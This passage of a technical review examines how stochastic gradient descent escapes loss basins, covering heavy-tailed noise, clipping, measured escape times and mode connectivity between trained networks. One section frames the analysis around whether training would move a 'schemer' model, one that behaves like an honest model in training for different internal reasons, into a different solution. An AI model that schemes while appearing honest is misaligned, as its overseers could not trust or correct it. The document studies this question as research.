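With heavy-tailed noise, the probability of a kick larger than x falls only as x^(−α), where α is the tail index. At α = 1.5, a kick ten times as large is about 32 times as rare. Under Gaussian noise, a kick of more than ten standard deviations has a probability of about 10⁻²³. The proposal uses α-stable distributions, which are Gaussian at α = 2 and have infinite variance at any smaller α. A sum of independent α-stable variables with the same α is also α-stable, so a larger minibatch would not make this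 noise Gaussian.

The escape time is easy to derive in one dimension. Let ε be the scale of the noise, and let the edge of the basin lie at a distance a on either side of the minimum. In the usual convention, jumps longer than a occur at a rate of (2/α)(ε/a)^α per unit of time. Between large jumps, descent returns the network to the bottom, so the network leaves when the first sufficiently long jump arrives:

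τ ≈ (α/2) · (a/ε)^α

*First Exit Time Analysis of Stochastic Gradient Descent Under Heavy-Tailed Gradient Noise* (Nguyen, Şimşekli and colleagues, 2019) takes this formula from earlier mathematical work. The escape time depends on the width of the basin but not on the height of the barrier. For α = 1.5, a = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is about 750, whether the barrier height is 0.1 or 10.

The learning rate also has a much weaker effect with rare large jumps than with Gaussian noise. In Şimşekli and colleagues' model, ε^α is proportional to η^(α−1), so the number of steps to escape scales as η^(−α). At α = 1.5, halving the learning rate multiplies the number of steps by 2.8. In the two-valley example with uniform Gaussian noise, halving the learning rate at T = 0.02 multiplies it by about 16,000.

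Heavy-tailed noise removes the long wait that made a comparison between basins impractical, but it favors the wider basin rather than the one with the lower loss. For two valleys on either side of a ridge, the long-run odds of being in A rather than B are (a_A/a_B)^α, where a_A and a_B are the distances from the two minima to the ridge. If A is twice as wide as B, the odds are 2.8 to 1 at α = 1.5. If they are equally wide, the odds are even, whatever the difference in loss.

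Şimşekli and colleagues note that the theory does not cover minima with completely flat directions, which are typical of large networks. The theory also describes a continuous process, whereas training takes discrete steps. Nguyen and colleagues proved that discrete steps give nearly the same escape probabilities if the learning rate is small enough, but the permitted learning rate shrinks as the run gets longer. Their proof also excludes losses that keep growing quadratically far from the minimum, as losses with weight decay do.

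The infinite tails are also unrealistic. Real minibatch noise is bounded, so no single step can escape the basin when the learning rate is small enough, and the power law can hold only over some range of learning rates.

### Clipping and the number of jumps

Gradient clipping, a common safeguard, shortens any update above a set length while keeping its direction. Wang and Rhee (2025), in *Global Dynamics of Heavy-Tailed SGDs in Nonconvex Loss Landscape*, analyzed its effect on heavy-tailed escapes. If no step can be longer than b, leaving a basin whose edge is farther away than b takes several large jumps. Let J be the smallest number of jumps that suffices. In one dimension, J is the distance to the edge divided by b, rounded up.

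A rough count gives the escape time. A kick large enough to matter has a probability of about η^α per step. The next one has to come before descent undoes the first, which takes about 1/η steps, so each further jump multiplies the probability by about η^α/η = η^(α−1). The number of steps to escape is therefore of order

1 / η^(J(α−1)+1)

For J = 1 this is the earlier η^(−α). With α = 1.5 and η = 0.001, and ignoring constants, the times are:

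| Jumps needed | Steps to escape |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 32,000 |
| 2 | about 1 million |
| 3 | about 32 million |

As the learning rate falls, the time SGD spends in the basins that take the most jumps to escape grows relative to the time it spends in the others. Wang and Rhee prove that the share of time spent in all other basins goes to zero, provided that typical escapes connect all the basins. Their one-parameter test landscape has two narrow basins, with minima about 0.2 from the nearest edge, and two wide ones, with minima more than 0.6 from the nearest edge. When clipping limits each step to 0.5, SGD needs one jump to leave a narrow basin and two to leave a wide one, so it avoids the narrow ones. Without clipping, one jump is enough to leave any basin, and SGD keeps visiting all four.

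Clipping thus makes a mild preference for wider basins nearly absolute, but only when a multiple of b lies between the widths being compared. For example, when b = 1, escape takes one jump from a basin of width 0.9 and two from a basin of width 1.1, but when b = 1.2, one jump is enough for either. The loss at the minimum again has no effect on the leading order of the escape time.

An earlier version of this work, *Eliminating Sharp Minima from SGD with Truncated Heavy-tailed Noise* (2021), considers noise with different tail indices in different directions. The escape time then depends on the most likely combination of jumps, which need not be the one with the fewest jumps. By the count above, two jumps in a direction with α = 1.2 give an exponent of 1.4, so escape is faster that way than by one jump in a direction with α = 1.5.

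In this theory, b limits the whole step and stays fixed as the learning rate shrinks. In practice, clipping often limits the gradient before the learning rate multiplies it. If the limit on the gradient is 1 and the learning rate is 0.001, plain SGD moves at most 0.001 per step and needs at least 300 steps to cover a distance of 0.3, so it cannot escape in a few jumps. The clipped noise is also bounded, so the exponential waiting times of the large-deviation theory should apply again, with the clipped gradient in place of the true one.

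Wang and Rhee also trained image classifiers, but had to inject heavy-tailed noise to get the effect. On CIFAR-10, plain SGD reached 74.5% test accuracy, SGD with clipping alone 74.2%, and SGD with injected noise and clipping 76.2%. They expected clipping alone to make little difference because it has little effect unless some steps are very large. These results suggest that ordinary minibatch noise in these networks rarely produced jumps of the size the theory requires, although accuracy is only an indirect measure of this.

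### The dispute over heavy tails

Whether minibatch noise is heavy-tailed has been in dispute since the 2019 proposal. Şimşekli and colleagues estimated tail indices of 1.0 to 1.2 for image classifiers on CIFAR-10, far from the Gaussian value of 2, and increasing the batch size had almost no effect on these estimates. Early in training, they saw the index fall to its lowest value just as the accuracy suddenly changed, which they interpreted as a jump. They could not tell whether the network had moved to another basin or to a better part of the same one.

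They also pointed out that SGD finds wide minima within a practical number of steps, whereas the Gaussian theory predicts that this would take exponentially long. This argument is now much weaker, because Wu and colleagues' instability account explains quick departures from sharp minima without heavy tails.

Xie and colleagues objected in 2020 to the way the index was measured. The 2019 estimates pooled the noise from all of a network's parameters and treated it as draws from a single distribution. However, noise is much stronger in some parameters than in others, and a mixture of narrow and wide Gaussians looks heavy-tailed. When Xie and colleagues repeated the experiment, noise pooled across parameters did look heavy-tailed. But the noise looked nearly Gaussian when they compared the size of the whole noise vector across minibatches, both in their small network and in ResNet-18, a larger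 image classifier. They accept that the noise may not be Gaussian for batches of about one example.

Pooling noise from different parameters can greatly lower the estimated tail index. The estimator sums entries in groups of K and compares the typical size of the sums with that of single entries. For independent α-stable entries, the sums grow as K^(1/α). Suppose instead that the noise in every parameter is exactly Gaussian, but 1% of the parameters have 100 times the standard deviation of the rest. With the entries in random order and K = 10,000, the estimated index is about 1.3, rather than the Gaussian value of 2. Correlations between entries can lower it further. If all entries in each group were equal, the sums would grow as K and the estimate would be 1 for any distribution. The low estimates from 2019 are therefore weak evidence of heavy tails.

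The Gaussian histograms are not conclusive either, because an escape might depend on a one-in-a-million minibatch that a histogram with an ordinary number of samples would miss.

Measurements on language models since then have mostly found heavy tails, and some of them avoid the pooling problem:

- *Sign-Based Optimizers Are Effective Under Heavy-Tailed Noise* (2026) examines randomly chosen single parameters of a small language model, nanoGPT, and finds more extreme values than a Gaussian would give. The pattern appears across layers, both at the start of training and after 4,000 steps. However, the study collects noise over successive steps, during which the network itself changes, and its numerical index comes from the 2019 estimator.
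- *Free Heavy-Tailed Lunch for Muon* (2026) reports results consistent with an index of about 1.5 for a language model with 70 million parameters. The batches held 512 sequences of 2,048 tokens, or about a million tokens, so averaging over a large batch had apparently not made the noise Gaussian.
- *Robust Langevin Sampling under State-Dependent Heavy-Tailed Noise with Applications to LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) measures the size of the whole noise vector for each minibatch, the quantity that looked Gaussian in Xie and colleagues' image classifiers. During fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B, a language model with four billion parameters, its distribution was heavy-tailed at all five checkpoints shown. The noise was also generally stronger when the weights were farther from their final values.

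The last of these answers the objection most directly because it does not pool parameters. The difference between image and language models may be real, and uneven word frequencies, as Huang and Deng suggest, would explain it.

For image classifiers with ordinary batch sizes, the Gaussian model is probably adequate for typical steps, while for language models the evidence favors heavier tails. Even with a low tail index, escape by jumps requires the largest actual step, after clipping and multiplication by the learning rate, to be comparable to the width of the basin. None of these three studies of language models reports a jump from one basin to another.

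## Escape times measured in test functions and small networks

An escape time is an average over random waits, so measuring one means repeating the same run many times. When the waits follow an exponential distribution, their standard deviation equals their mean, and 100 runs give the average to within about 10%. Researchers have therefore timed escapes in test functions and in networks with at most a few thousand parameters. They also had to decide when a run had left its basin, and their criteria differ a lot:

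| Experiment | System | Runs per setting | What counted as leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Azizian and colleagues | two-parameter function | 500 | arriving at the global minimum |
| Xie and colleagues | ten-parameter function | 100 | crossing the edge of the valley |
| Xie and colleagues | networks with ten hidden neurons | 100 | any parameter moving by more than 0.05 |
| Mori and colleagues | network with 7,861 parameters | 100 | the loss passing a threshold |
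| Ersoy and Wiesner | linear network with 170 parameters | 50 | the test error falling past a halfway mark |

### Functions with a known pass

Azizian and colleagues ran the cleanest test in 2025, on their function with three minima (a variant of the "three-hump camel", a standard optimization benchmark). SGD started near the middle minimum, with Gaussian noise of equal strength in both directions, and each run ended when it came within 0.01 of the global minimum. The logarithm of the average number of steps rose linearly with 1/η, as large deviation theory predicts.

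The theory also predicts the slope of that line from the height of the climb and the variance of the noise. A line with the predicted slope had an R² (the share of the variation that a line accounts for) of 0.97, compared with 0.99 for the best-fitting line. The distribution of times had two peaks. One corresponds roughly to runs that went straight to the global minimum, and the other to runs that first fell into the third minimum and had to climb out.

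The agreement in slope matters because a straight line alone can't distinguish the theories. But the noise in this test was uniform, so the test confirms the mathematics without showing how well it describes minibatch noise.

In 2020, Xie and colleagues measured escape times under minibatch noise. Their test function is a sum of ten identical curves, one for each parameter, each with two valleys separated by a barrier. The noise came from shifting the function by a different random amount for each training example. All ten parameters started in the deeper valley, and a run ended when it crossed the edge of that valley. The logarithm of the escape time rose linearly with the batch size, the inverse of the learning rate and the inverse of the sharpness, and all the correlations were above 0.99.

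These three lines are less independent than they look. To vary the sharpness, Xie and colleagues used the same rescaling as in their uniform-noise test, multiplying every parameter by √k inside the loss. Let f̂ be the minibatch loss before this change, and let φ = √k · θ. An SGD step then becomes

φₜ₊₁ = φₜ − kη ∇f̂(φₜ)

This is exactly SGD on the original loss with a learning rate of kη. If the boundary is rescaled too, making the landscape k times sharper is equivalent to multiplying the learning rate by k.

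The dependence on B/η also holds for Gaussian minibatch noise of any shape, because its covariance is always proportional to 1/B. The results therefore support an exponential dependence on B/η, but do not test whether noise aligned with the curvature makes sharp basins easier to leave than flat ones. Testing that would require comparing two basins with equal barriers and different curvatures at the same learning rate.

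Liu and colleagues tested the correction for finite step size in 2021. They started SGD at the bottom of a one-parameter bowl with a curvature of 1 and averaged the rise in loss over 50,000 runs. Their discrete formula matched the measurements closely. The continuous formula underestimated the rise and failed completely as the learning rate approached 2, the limit of stability. This is good evidence about the spread of runs inside a basin, but the evidence on escapes is weaker because they had to fit a constant.

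### Boxes and thresholds in place of basins

The boundary of a basin in a neural network isn't known in advance, so Xie and colleagues measured escape using a fixed threshold. They trained small networks on four datasets, including one of medieval Bible handwriting and one of banknotes, then counted the steps until any weight had moved more than 0.05 from its trained value. The logarithm of this time followed the same linear relationships as before.

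They argue that any small neighborhood of the starting point can serve as the inside of a valley, though they did not know which valleys their boxes contained. The edge of a box need not be near a ridge, so a network can leave the box while still on the slope of its original valley, and plain gradient descent would then take it back down.

One of their additional experiments shows that the exponential fit is not evidence of a barrier. They applied the same procedure to logistic regression, a classifier without hidden layers, timed how long the weights stayed within 0.1 of the minimum at zero, and again found straight lines. The loss of logistic regression is convex, so it has a single basin and no barriers, although they assumed that other basins surrounded the starting point. The exponential law therefore also describes how long noise takes to push the weights a fixed distance up the side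 of a single basin.

Mori and colleagues note that it is hard to tell when a network crosses a barrier, so they measured the first-passage time, the time until the loss first exceeds a chosen multiple c of its value at the minimum. Their theory predicts that this time grows as a power of c, with an exponent of B/(ηh) + 1 − n/2, where h is the curvature and n is the effective dimension.

The first test was linear regression with 10,000 examples, a learning rate of 0.1 and a batch size of 1. The loss is a single bowl whose curvature is close to 1 in every direction, so h and n are known without fitting. The measured escape times grew with the predicted exponents. In a separate one-parameter test, the share of time SGD spent at each loss also followed the predicted power law, with a slight deviation at a learning rate of 1, where the continuous approximation is poor.

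They then trained a network with one hidden layer of ten neurons to tell odd digits from even ones. After 100,000 steps the loss had settled at about 0.035, and they assumed the network was near a minimum. From there they restarted SGD with a batch size of 10 and several learning rates, and the escape times again followed power laws. To compare the results with theory, they set h to the measured curvature of 95.6 and n to the fitted value of 9.

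Choosing n to fit the data weakens the test, but the test is still informative. Changing n shifts the exponent by the same amount at every learning rate, so it cannot produce the right differences between them. For example, lowering the rate from 0.01 to 0.005 should raise the exponent by about 10.5 for any n. The good match across learning rates therefore supports the B/(ηh) term, while the evidence for the n/2 term comes mainly from the linear regression.

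Reaching a threshold is still much easier than crossing a pass of the same height. The loss can reach the threshold in any direction, and usually does so in the sharpest one, where the noise is strongest, but an escape has to go through the pass. Suppose the pass in this network lay in a direction with a curvature of 20. At a learning rate of 0.01, B/(ηh) would be 50 in that direction, compared with 10.5 in the sharpest one. If the loss at the pass were twice the loss at the minimum, the escape would take about 2³⁹·⁵, or 800 billion, times as long as the measured first-passage time. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the noise grows with the loss, but it does not show how long this network would take to change basins.

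### Telling a power law from an exponential

A power law and an exponential law can be hard to distinguish. If the exponent is 10, the power law increases the first-passage time by a factor of about 58 as c goes from 1.2 to 1.8. An exponential law with a fitted slope stays within about 10% of the power law throughout this range, which is no more than the sampling error of 100 runs. A straight line on a plot of log time against log c is therefore weak evidence for a power law unless c covers a wide range.

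A wide range of c is practical only when the exponent is small. With an exponent of 4 and c from 1.5 to 6, the best exponential fit is off by a factor of about 1.6, an error large enough to detect easily with 100 runs.

A more decisive experiment would keep the barrier fixed and change the loss at the minimum, which can be done with squared error by adding random errors to the training targets. On a large dataset, this raises the loss by the same amount everywhere, so the barrier and the curvatures stay the same while the gradient noise becomes stronger. Suppose the barrier is 0.1, B/(ηh) is 4 and n is 2, and reducing the errors in the targets lowers the loss at the minimum from 0.2 to 0.02. Under the power law, the escape time would rise by a factor of 256. Under an exponential law whose temperature comes from the noise at the minimum, it would rise by a factor of about 66 million. The test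 needs a system with two known basins, so that the experimenter can check that a run that has left one arrives in the other.

### A small network with known minima

Ersoy and Wiesner (2026) used a network with three layers of weights and no nonlinear activation, so they could work out its minima mathematically. The data contain two features, one slightly weaker than the other. Learning a feature increases a penalty on large weights, and for a range of penalty strengths there is one minimum where the network has learned only the stronger feature and another where it has learned both.

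The network was trapped in a one-feature state by training it with a penalty just too high for the weaker feature, then lowering the penalty from 0.361 to 0.32. At a learning rate of 0.08, it stayed in that state for about 5,500 passes through the data before it suddenly learned the second feature. From a random start, it learned both in about ten passes. This transition is much closer to a real change of basin than leaving a box or passing a loss threshold.

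They then measured escape times at five learning rates between 0.0005 and 0.005, with a batch size of 64. The logarithm of the escape time was nearly linear in B/η, with an R² of 0.991. This is weaker support for an exponential law than it seems, because they counted time in passes through the data, and the parameters move less per pass when the learning rate is lower. Even if there were no barrier and the escape time were proportional to 1/η, the same plot would have an R² of about 0.91.

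The slope is a bigger problem because it implies a barrier of 0.15, while they calculate a true barrier of 0.003. They attribute the difference to the widths of the valley and the pass in 170 dimensions, but the width term in their formula is proportional to the temperature, so dividing by the temperature makes it a constant that shifts the line up or down without changing its slope. The error may instead be in the temperature estimate, which they based on the total gradient noise over all parameters. If the noise along the escape route is much weaker than that total, the fitted barrier is too high by the same factor.

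The calculated barrier is doubtful too. For a penalty β, their equations give the loss, with the penalty included, as

½(λ − 0.8)² + (3β/2) · λ^(2/3)

where λ is how much of the weaker feature the network has learned. At β = 0.32 the pass is at λ ≈ 0.09, not at 0.41 as they report, and the barrier out of the trapped state is about 0.028. The minimum on the other side, at λ ≈ 0.34, is about 0.020 higher than the trapped state. On these figures, the noise carried the network to a solution that predicts better but has a higher total loss, although Ersoy and Wiesner call it the global minimum. The reported settings may contain a slip, since one caption gives the penalty as 0.03. Until someone clears this up, the experiment is evidence that noise can move a small network between two minima, but not that it favors the one with the lower loss.

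### Real and artificial noise of the same size

In 2019, Zhu and colleagues tested whether the direction of the noise matters when its total size is fixed. They used a two-parameter function with a sharp minimum and an equally low flat one. Starting from the sharp minimum, they ran plain gradient descent with several kinds of artificial noise, all with the same expected squared length. They did 100 runs of 500 steps for each kind. Runs with noise entirely along the sharpest direction reached the flat basin most often. Runs with noise proportional to the Hessian also reached it far more often than runs with uniform noise.

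For a network with 11,330 parameters, they used 1,000 correctly labelled clothing images and 200 with random labels. Full-gradient descent ran for 3,000 steps and fitted every image. From that point they continued with ordinary SGD or with full-gradient descent plus artificial noise:

- Ordinary SGD left the sharp region, and so did artificial noise restricted to the sharpest direction, to the 20 strongest directions of the SGD noise or to the 20 sharpest directions of the Hessian.
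- Uniform noise of the same total size stayed where it was. Noise with the right strength for each individual parameter, but without the correlations between parameters, stayed too.

The last kind of noise failed, which shows that matching the noise parameter by parameter isn't enough. In VGG-11, an image classifier with almost ten million parameters, SGD also reached flatter solutions and higher test accuracy than gradient descent with either uniform or uncorrelated noise.

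In the networks, however, Zhu and colleagues judged escape by test accuracy and sharpness, and did not look for a barrier. In the clothing-image experiment, the departures from the minimum happened within the first 50 steps. The comparison with matched noise can't rule out the instability that Wu and colleagues described. Zhu and colleagues kept rescaling the artificial noise to match the size of the SGD noise, so it could grow as the network moved away from the minimum, and aligned noise could then set off the same runaway growth. Uniform noise would be far less likely to do this, because it puts only about one part in 11,330 of its total into the sharpest direction. Running plain gradient descent without the noise after the departure would have shown whether the network returned to its old minimum.

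### The loss gap and larger networks

None of these experiments varied the loss gap between two basins while keeping their sharpness the same. Azizian and colleagues changed the learning rate on a fixed landscape, and Zhu and colleagues gave their two minima the same loss. *Noise-Driven Exploration and Transient Freezing Select Flat Minima in Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also used two valleys of equal depth in its simulations, so it tested selection by flatness but not by loss. Half of the 2,000 simulations per setting started in each valley, and stronger noise raised the share that ended in the flatter one.

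The missing test would be easy to run on a function of two parameters. Slightly tilting a landscape with two equal valleys lowers one and raises the other but hardly changes their shapes, because a tilt adds no curvature. The test would count how many runs end in the lower valley after a fixed number of steps. For a height gap of 0.001 and a barrier of 0.1, the earlier limit for uniform noise is about 53% of runs in the lower valley after a million relaxation times. With 100 runs the standard error is 5 percentage points, so telling 53% from an even split would take more than 1,000 runs. With a barrier of 0.005 the limit is 94%, and a few dozen runs would be enough. Repeating the count with minibatch noise would show how much small differences in noise between the valleys can hide or reverse the effect of the gap.

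No one appears to have published an escape time for a network of practical size after locating both basins and the pass between them. *Emergent Low-Dimensional Topological Dynamics Dictate Generalization and Escape Mechanics* (2026) offers an escape law for networks with billions of parameters and tests it in a synthetic simulation. But the law describes escape from a saddle, where the loss already falls in some direction and there is no barrier to climb. Huang and Deng's November 2026 review illustrates barrier crossing with a figure that they describe as qualitative and not a faithful simulation of minibatch SGD.

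## Whether trained networks are separated by barriers at all

Every escape time calculated so far assumes a barrier of some height. Draxler and colleagues found nearly level paths between solutions, which suggests that the barriers in large networks may be very low. If a path is level, the time to get from one solution to the other depends on how fast training drifts along it.

### Curved paths of nearly constant loss

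Garipov, Izmailov and colleagues (2018), in *Loss Surfaces, Mode Connectivity, and Fast Ensembling of DNNs*, found such paths in the same year as Draxler and colleagues, using a simpler method. They train two networks, θ_A and θ_B, from different random starting points and join them by a curve with one adjustable point m:

φ(t) = (1 − t)² θ_A + 2t(1 − t) m + t² θ_B, with t from 0 to 1

At each step, the search draws a random t, computes the gradient of the loss at φ(t) and moves m to reduce the loss there. Repeating this lowers the average loss along the curve. The table gives the highest training loss on the straight line and on the curve for two families of image classifiers, VGG and ResNet. CIFAR-100 is a harder version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes.

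| Network and dataset | End points | Straight line | Curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.040 | 2.57 | 0.040 |
| ResNet-158, CIFAR-10 | 0.015 | 2.61 | 0.022 |
| VGG-16, CIFAR-100 | 0.141 | 4.94 | 0.141 |
| ResNet-164, CIFAR-100 | 0.080 | 5.53 | 0.098 |

For ResNet-164, the loss rises by 0.018 along the curve, about 300 times less than along the straight line.

They also connected two small recurrent networks trained to predict the next word of a text. On test text, the loss was about 4.37 at the ends and rose to at most 6.42 along the straight line and 4.43 along the curve, so the curve's barrier was about 0.06. If the true barrier on the training text were also 0.06, then under the uniform-noise limit, the odds favoring a solution with a loss lower by 0.001 would be only about 1.25 to 1 after a million relaxation times.

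Draxler and colleagues tested more networks, and their results vary more than the ResNet-20 figures suggest. The highest training loss on the path was between one and eight times the loss at the ends. The loss rose from 0.0005 to 0.0026 for the largest DenseNet on CIFAR-10, and from 0.04 to 0.30 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100. With a gap of 0.001, the limit on the odds would be about 700 to 1 for the DenseNet and 1.06 to 1 for ResNet-56. The true barriers may be lower than the measured ones, so these results can't establish that selection by loss is weak.

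For ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, the training loss first fell below the height of the pass at epoch 104 of 136, so a barrier of this height could only matter in the last quarter of training.

The networks at the two ends are different. In Draxler and colleagues' ResNets and DenseNets, the two networks' sets of misclassified images overlapped by at most 70%. Garipov and colleagues found that averaging the predictions of one end point with those of a network 40% of the way along the curve was as accurate as averaging the predictions of the two end points.

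*Using Mode Connectivity for Loss Landscape Analysis* (2018) later found low-loss curves between networks trained with different schemes and from different starting points. In *Loss Surface Simplexes for Mode Connecting Volumes and Fast Ensembling* (2021), Benton, Maddox and colleagues found multidimensional low-loss regions that join many independently trained networks.

### How a spare neuron opens a level path

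Draxler and colleagues explain the level paths by spare capacity. Suppose that two hidden neurons, P and Q, have to exchange roles. If the network has no other neurons, some of its answers will be wrong partway through the exchange. A third neuron R whose outgoing weight is zero avoids this:

1. R's incoming weights change until they equal Q's. R has no effect on the output, so the loss stays the same.
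2. Q's outgoing weight moves gradually to R. The two neurons now respond identically, so only the sum of their outgoing weights matters.
3. Q is now free to take over P's role in the same way, after which P takes over R's.

This exchange also shows why SGD might not follow a level path. While R's outgoing weight is zero, the gradient on its incoming weights is zero for every training example, so neither descent nor minibatch noise can carry out the first step.

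### Reordering the neurons

Many linear barriers exist only because two networks have similar neurons in a different order. Consider a network with two hidden ReLU neurons. One has incoming and outgoing weights of 1, and the other has incoming and outgoing weights of −1, so the network returns its input. Exchanging the neurons gives a different point in parameter space but the same function. Halfway between the two points, all four weights are zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

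*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) counts about 10^55,109 equivalent orderings of the neurons in ResNet-50. Every reordered copy of solution A has the same loss and behavior as A, so a network in basin B doesn't have to reach A itself. The relevant barrier is the lowest one on the way to any of these copies.

Entezari, Sedghi and colleagues conjectured that if networks are wide enough, the hidden units of most SGD solutions can be reordered so that the linear barriers between the solutions vanish (*The Role of Permutation Invariance in Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks*, 2021). As indirect evidence, they found in experiments on more than 3,000 trained networks that the barriers between independently trained networks resembled those between random reorderings of a single network, as the conjecture would predict. They proved the conjecture only for networks with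 one wide hidden layer at random initialization.

Ainsworth and colleagues then looked for the right orderings directly, using three methods. The first pairs neurons that respond similarly to the training data. The second pairs neurons with similar weights and runs in seconds to minutes. The third is much slower and searches for the ordering with the lowest loss at the midpoint. After matching, the linear barrier was zero for networks trained on handwritten digits and for widened ResNets trained on CIFAR-10.

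Matching failed in several other cases:

- ResNet-20 and VGG-16 at their standard widths kept a barrier.
- On ImageNet, a much larger image dataset, matching removed only 67% of the barrier.
- Early in training, the methods could not find an ordering that removed the barrier.
- Ainsworth and colleagues constructed a pair of solutions that no reordering connects linearly, although SGD would not normally find them.

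Except for the constructed pair, these failures don't prove that no suitable ordering exists, since nobody can check them all.

Jordan (2022), in *REPAIR*, traced part of the problem to averaging, which makes the activity of the neurons in the averaged network vary too little from one input to another. Rescaling that activity improves performance. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) reports a much larger drop in performance after matching than Ainsworth and colleagues had found. The conjecture therefore has good support for wide networks on simple tasks, but not in general.

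*Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) points out that the conjecture, in its formal version, also implies a low-loss path with a single bend between any two solutions in the set, without reordering either one. Each solution θ has a reordered copy θ′ with no linear barrier to any solution in the set, including θ itself, so the path can run straight from θ to θ′ and then straight to the other solution. Garipov and colleagues also found paths of this shape.

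### Transformers and other recent results

Transformers have further symmetries. According to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), there is usually a barrier on the straight line between two networks, but it often disappears once researchers account for reorderings, rotations of the internal coordinates and similar changes that don't change the network's function.

*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) replaced layers of pretrained transformers with mixture-of-experts layers, which contain several parallel subnetworks. After fine-tuning from three independent initializations, the networks were linearly connected once matched. This is weaker evidence than the same result would be for networks trained separately from scratch, because the rest of each network started from the same pretrained weights.

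*Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity* (2025) introduced a search method for curved paths that also works on transformers. The paper suggests that all solutions found by SGD may lie in one connected low-loss region. *Misalignment of Low-Loss Regions Causes Grokking* (2026) used the method on networks that had learned addition modulo 97. Along the path, the loss stayed below 0.0015 and the accuracy above 99.85%, and ten repetitions gave similar results.

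A path can have a barrier that matters even if its loss never exceeds a value as low as 0.0015. If the loss at the end points were 0.00001, it could still rise by a factor of 150 along the path. When the gradient noise shrinks with the loss, that ratio determines how hard the barrier is to cross.

*Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) extends the search to generative models and notes that studies of independently trained networks are still few and mostly empirical. Evidence on large language models pretrained from separate random starts seems to be missing.

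### Networks that use different mechanisms

Two networks trained the same way may be easy to connect because they solve the task the same way. A schemer and an honest model would behave alike in training for different internal reasons, so networks with different mechanisms are a closer comparison to that pair.

Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022), in *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, created such networks by adding a small box to each CIFAR-10 image, whose position indicated the correct label. Networks trained on these images relied on the box, while networks trained without boxes ignored it. Both kinds did well on images with correctly placed boxes, but moving the boxes to random positions greatly reduced the accuracy of only the networks trained with them.

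For ResNet-18 and VGG-13, the straight line between the two kinds of network had a barrier even after their neurons were matched, but curves like those of Garipov and colleagues connected them without one. Lubana and colleagues also argue from earlier theorems that a connecting path always exists if the network has enough spare parameters. So the difference in mechanism made the networks harder to connect by a straight line, but did not put them in separate valleys.

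"Mechanistic Mode Connectivity" conjectures that if no reordering of neurons removes the linear barrier between two networks, the networks must use different mechanisms. Some models with different mechanisms are also linearly connected, so a low linear barrier doesn't prove that two models work in the same way.

They then tested whether further training would change the mechanism. The starting network had learned from images of which 60% contained the box, and they fine-tuned it on 2,500 images without boxes:

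| Test images | Ordinary fine-tuning | Fine-tuning that forces a linear barrier |
|---|---|---|
| No box | 75.7% | 74.1% |
| Box in a random position | 23.6% | 73.4% |
| Wrong image, box kept | 83.4% | 8.8% |

In the last row, an answer is correct if it matches the label that the box indicates, and guessing would give about 10%. Ordinary fine-tuning left the network dependent on the box. The second method, designed for this purpose, adds a penalty that pushes the network away from solutions linearly connected to the old one. It also adds a term that makes the network treat images with and without boxes alike.

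This doesn't show that training would keep a mechanism that raises the loss. The fine-tuning images had no boxes, so a network could fit them while keeping its box detector, and removing the detector would have done little to lower the loss.

### A network class without bad valleys

*Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2026) proves that no barrier traps the training of tree tensor networks. These are trees of small maps, each linear in each of its inputs separately, as the product x·y is. They can compute any logical formula in which each variable appears once.

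The main theorem is that every local minimum with minimum norm is a global minimum with zero loss. Minimum norm means that no weights with a smaller norm compute the same function. Without this condition, Furman and colleagues still prove that any parameter setting with positive loss has a path to a lower loss along which the loss never rises. In the two-basin problem, this means that a solution B with a loss of 0.001 cannot have a barrier on every side if a solution A with zero loss exists. The proof of the main theorem is computer-checked.

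Training can be slow even without a barrier. These networks can represent functions such as parity, which tells whether the number of ones among n inputs is odd. Furman and colleagues describe a saddle, representing a half-learned solution, from which the loss can fall by at most C · r^(n/2+1) within a small distance r, where C is a constant. With 32 inputs and r = 0.1, this limit is C · 10⁻¹⁷. They also show that gradient descent cannot learn every function in this class in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with its size.

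The theorem's assumptions exclude most practical networks. It requires squared error averaged over all possible inputs, a tree-shaped network and a target that the network can represent exactly. Bad minima can appear when these conditions are relaxed. Language models violate at least two of these conditions, because they use cross-entropy and their loss cannot reach zero on unpredictable text.

### How fast training drifts along a level valley

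Suppose that a valley of length ℓ leads from B to A and that the loss falls evenly by δ along the way. The slope is δ/ℓ, and gradient descent moves at that speed, so the journey takes

ℓ²/δ units of time, or ℓ²/(ηδ) steps

Descent takes longer when the loss falls unevenly, because the gentle stretches add more time than the steep ones save.

Garipov and colleagues' VGG-16 networks on CIFAR-10 were 50 units apart, and the curve between them was 1.55 times as long as the straight line, or about 78 units. With a loss gap of 0.001 and a learning rate of 0.1, plain descent along the curve would take about 60 million steps. Momentum of 0.9 would reduce this to about 6 million, far more than the roughly 39,000 steps in an ordinary run of 200 passes with a batch size of 256. The number of steps depends strongly on distance. If a copy of A were only 5 units away along the valley, plain descent would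 need 250,000 steps.

Stronger noise can move the network along the valley faster, but it weakens the bias toward A. If the noise along the valley has a constant strength D, the network diffuses a distance ℓ in about ℓ²/(2D) units of time, and the long-run odds of A over the other end are exp(δ/D). The odds are close to even when D is much larger than δ, and with weaker noise the network takes at least about ℓ²/(2δ) to cover the distance. So a small gap δ can have a strong effect only in runs of around ℓ²/δ or longer. This minimum length grows with the square of the distance, whereas the time to cross a barrier grows exponentially with its height.

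Minibatch noise along the valley is probably too weak to help much, as Xie and colleagues concluded.

The slope of the loss also has a competitor. Di Carlo, Goddard and Schwab (2025), in *Entropic Confinement and Mode Connectivity in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, argue that noise pushes a network along a level valley towards its flatter parts. In their two-parameter example, the loss is ½g(y)x², so the floor at x = 0 is perfectly level and g(y) is the curvature of the walls. Noise keeps x away from zero, and the loss at a given x is higher where the walls are steeper. With uniform noise the average of x² is T/g(y), and the average force along the valley is

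−½ g′(y) · T/g(y) = −d/dy [ (T/2) ln g(y) ]

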